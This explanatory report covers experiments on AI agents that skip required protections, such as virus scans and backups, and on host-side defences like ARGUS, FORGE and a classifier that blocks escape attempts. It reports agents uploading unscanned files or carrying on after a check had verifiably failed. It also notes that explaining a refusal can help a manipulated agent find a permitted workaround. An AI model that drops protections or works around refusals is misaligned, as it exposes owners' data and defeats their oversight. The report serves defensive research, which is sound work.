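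After a failure aimed at the protective service, agents dropped the protection and carried on in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%). With random faults, they did so in 9 of 247 runs (3.6%), partly because random faults affected the protective services less often. Agents still completed the task in 39 of the 50 runs in which they dropped the protection.

Agents also skipped a required protection in 33.5% of the runs where every service worked, so failures were not the only cause. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a failure, but in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults it had ignored the protection from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept every protection in all 36 of its runs with targeted faults. Most of the models were old by late 2026 and the differences between them were large, so the average is a poor guide to any particular agent.

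Better error messages did not reliably help. In a second experiment, agents dropped protections about equally often whether the error reported a failure, an incomplete check or an unknown result. In 68 runs, they planned to continue without protection even after a tool verified that the check had not succeeded.

A rate limit can itself lead to harm if an agent's virus scanner shares an allowance with other programs. Those programs can use up the allowance, so the scan fails while the upload service still works, and the agent can upload an unscanned file. Owners should give scanners, backups and permission checks their own allowances, and have the host refuse any upload that hasn't been scanned.

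Ma and colleagues' defence, ARGUS, attaches each requirement to the effect it protects. An upload needs a valid scan whichever tool performs it, so the agent can't avoid the requirement by switching tools. ARGUS works in three steps:

1. It records which requirements the agent has met, and for which version of the file and which destination. If the file changes, the old scan no longer counts.
2. If the agent proposes another way to finish the task, ARGUS can try the plan on an isolated copy. A plan that changes a file and then backs it up fails, because the original is already gone.
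3. Before each real operation, ARGUS checks the requirements again, in case something has changed since the trial.

In a separate experiment, agents lost a required protection 97 times in the 288 runs without ARGUS and never in the 576 runs with it. Like other fixed checks, ARGUS prevents these losses by design as long as every sensitive operation passes through it. The experiment is more informative about how much work the agents completed after a refusal.

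### Responses to a refused call

The safest response is to end the task, because the agent then can't use what it has learned from the refusal or look for a workaround. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier used during tests of the company's models. If a model tries to escape the test environment, the classifier blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person.

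Ending a task when a call is refused would stop some harmless work, because some refusals are mistakes. Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% for Claude Code's auto mode. At that rate, about 18% of harmless tasks with 50 calls would not finish if mistakes were independent and each one ended the task. An attacker could also stop the agent by planting text that provokes a forbidden call.

Explaining the refusal works well when the agent has only missed a step. Palumbo and colleagues tested agents that needed a supervisor's approval before consulting a medicines database. In 15 runs without FORGE, the agents consulted it 40 times without approval. With FORGE, they received an explanation, got approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions, but with FORGE the mean time per run rose from 59 to 67 seconds and the cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents.

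On customer-service tasks, FORGE's refusals improved the results. Among the airline tasks where it blocked at least one call, the success rate was 31 points higher than without FORGE. The benchmark requires agents to follow the airline's policy, so a refusal gave them a chance to correct a mistake that would otherwise have made them fail the task.

But explaining why a call was blocked can also help a manipulated agent find one that the rules permit. Another FORGE demonstration reduced this risk by withholding the user's private messages from the second attempt. A manager's agent asked a personal agent when its user was free, and FORGE blocked the first answer, which mentioned medical appointments. For the second attempt, the model received only its rejected answer and the objection, and it replied with just the times. A language model judged whether the answers revealed too much, so this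 check can miss a carefully worded leak.

Asking the owner for approval makes sense when the rules can't determine what the owner wants, such as when an email about prices might be part of a negotiation. The request should show which private files and outside texts the agent read before it wrote the email, because the email itself may look normal. Requests should also be rare, since people review them less carefully when they see many.

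The host can also point the agent to a permitted alternative. Ma and colleagues compared plain refusals with refusals that included guidance on meeting the missing requirement. After service failures, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with plain refusals and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to all 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly all tasks either way, and Qwen Plus improved only a little. Agents had the same recovery tools in both conditions and ran only 21 plans that ARGUS had tested beforehand, so the guidance probably mattered more than the advance testing.

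Someone has to build each alternative and make sure that it protects the data as well as the original route does and stops working when the permission behind it ends. In scripted tests, a version of ARGUS that did not recheck permissions accepted all 112 operations that relied on outdated permissions, and a version that did recheck refused them all.

The kitchen-equipment firm could choose a response for each rule. If an email to a supplier depends on both the supplier's text and the firm's private prices, the host should hold it and ask the proprietor. If the agent tries to delete a record that has no recent backup, the host can report this and offer to make one. If the agent tries to access a credential that no task requires, the host should end the session and alert the proprietor.
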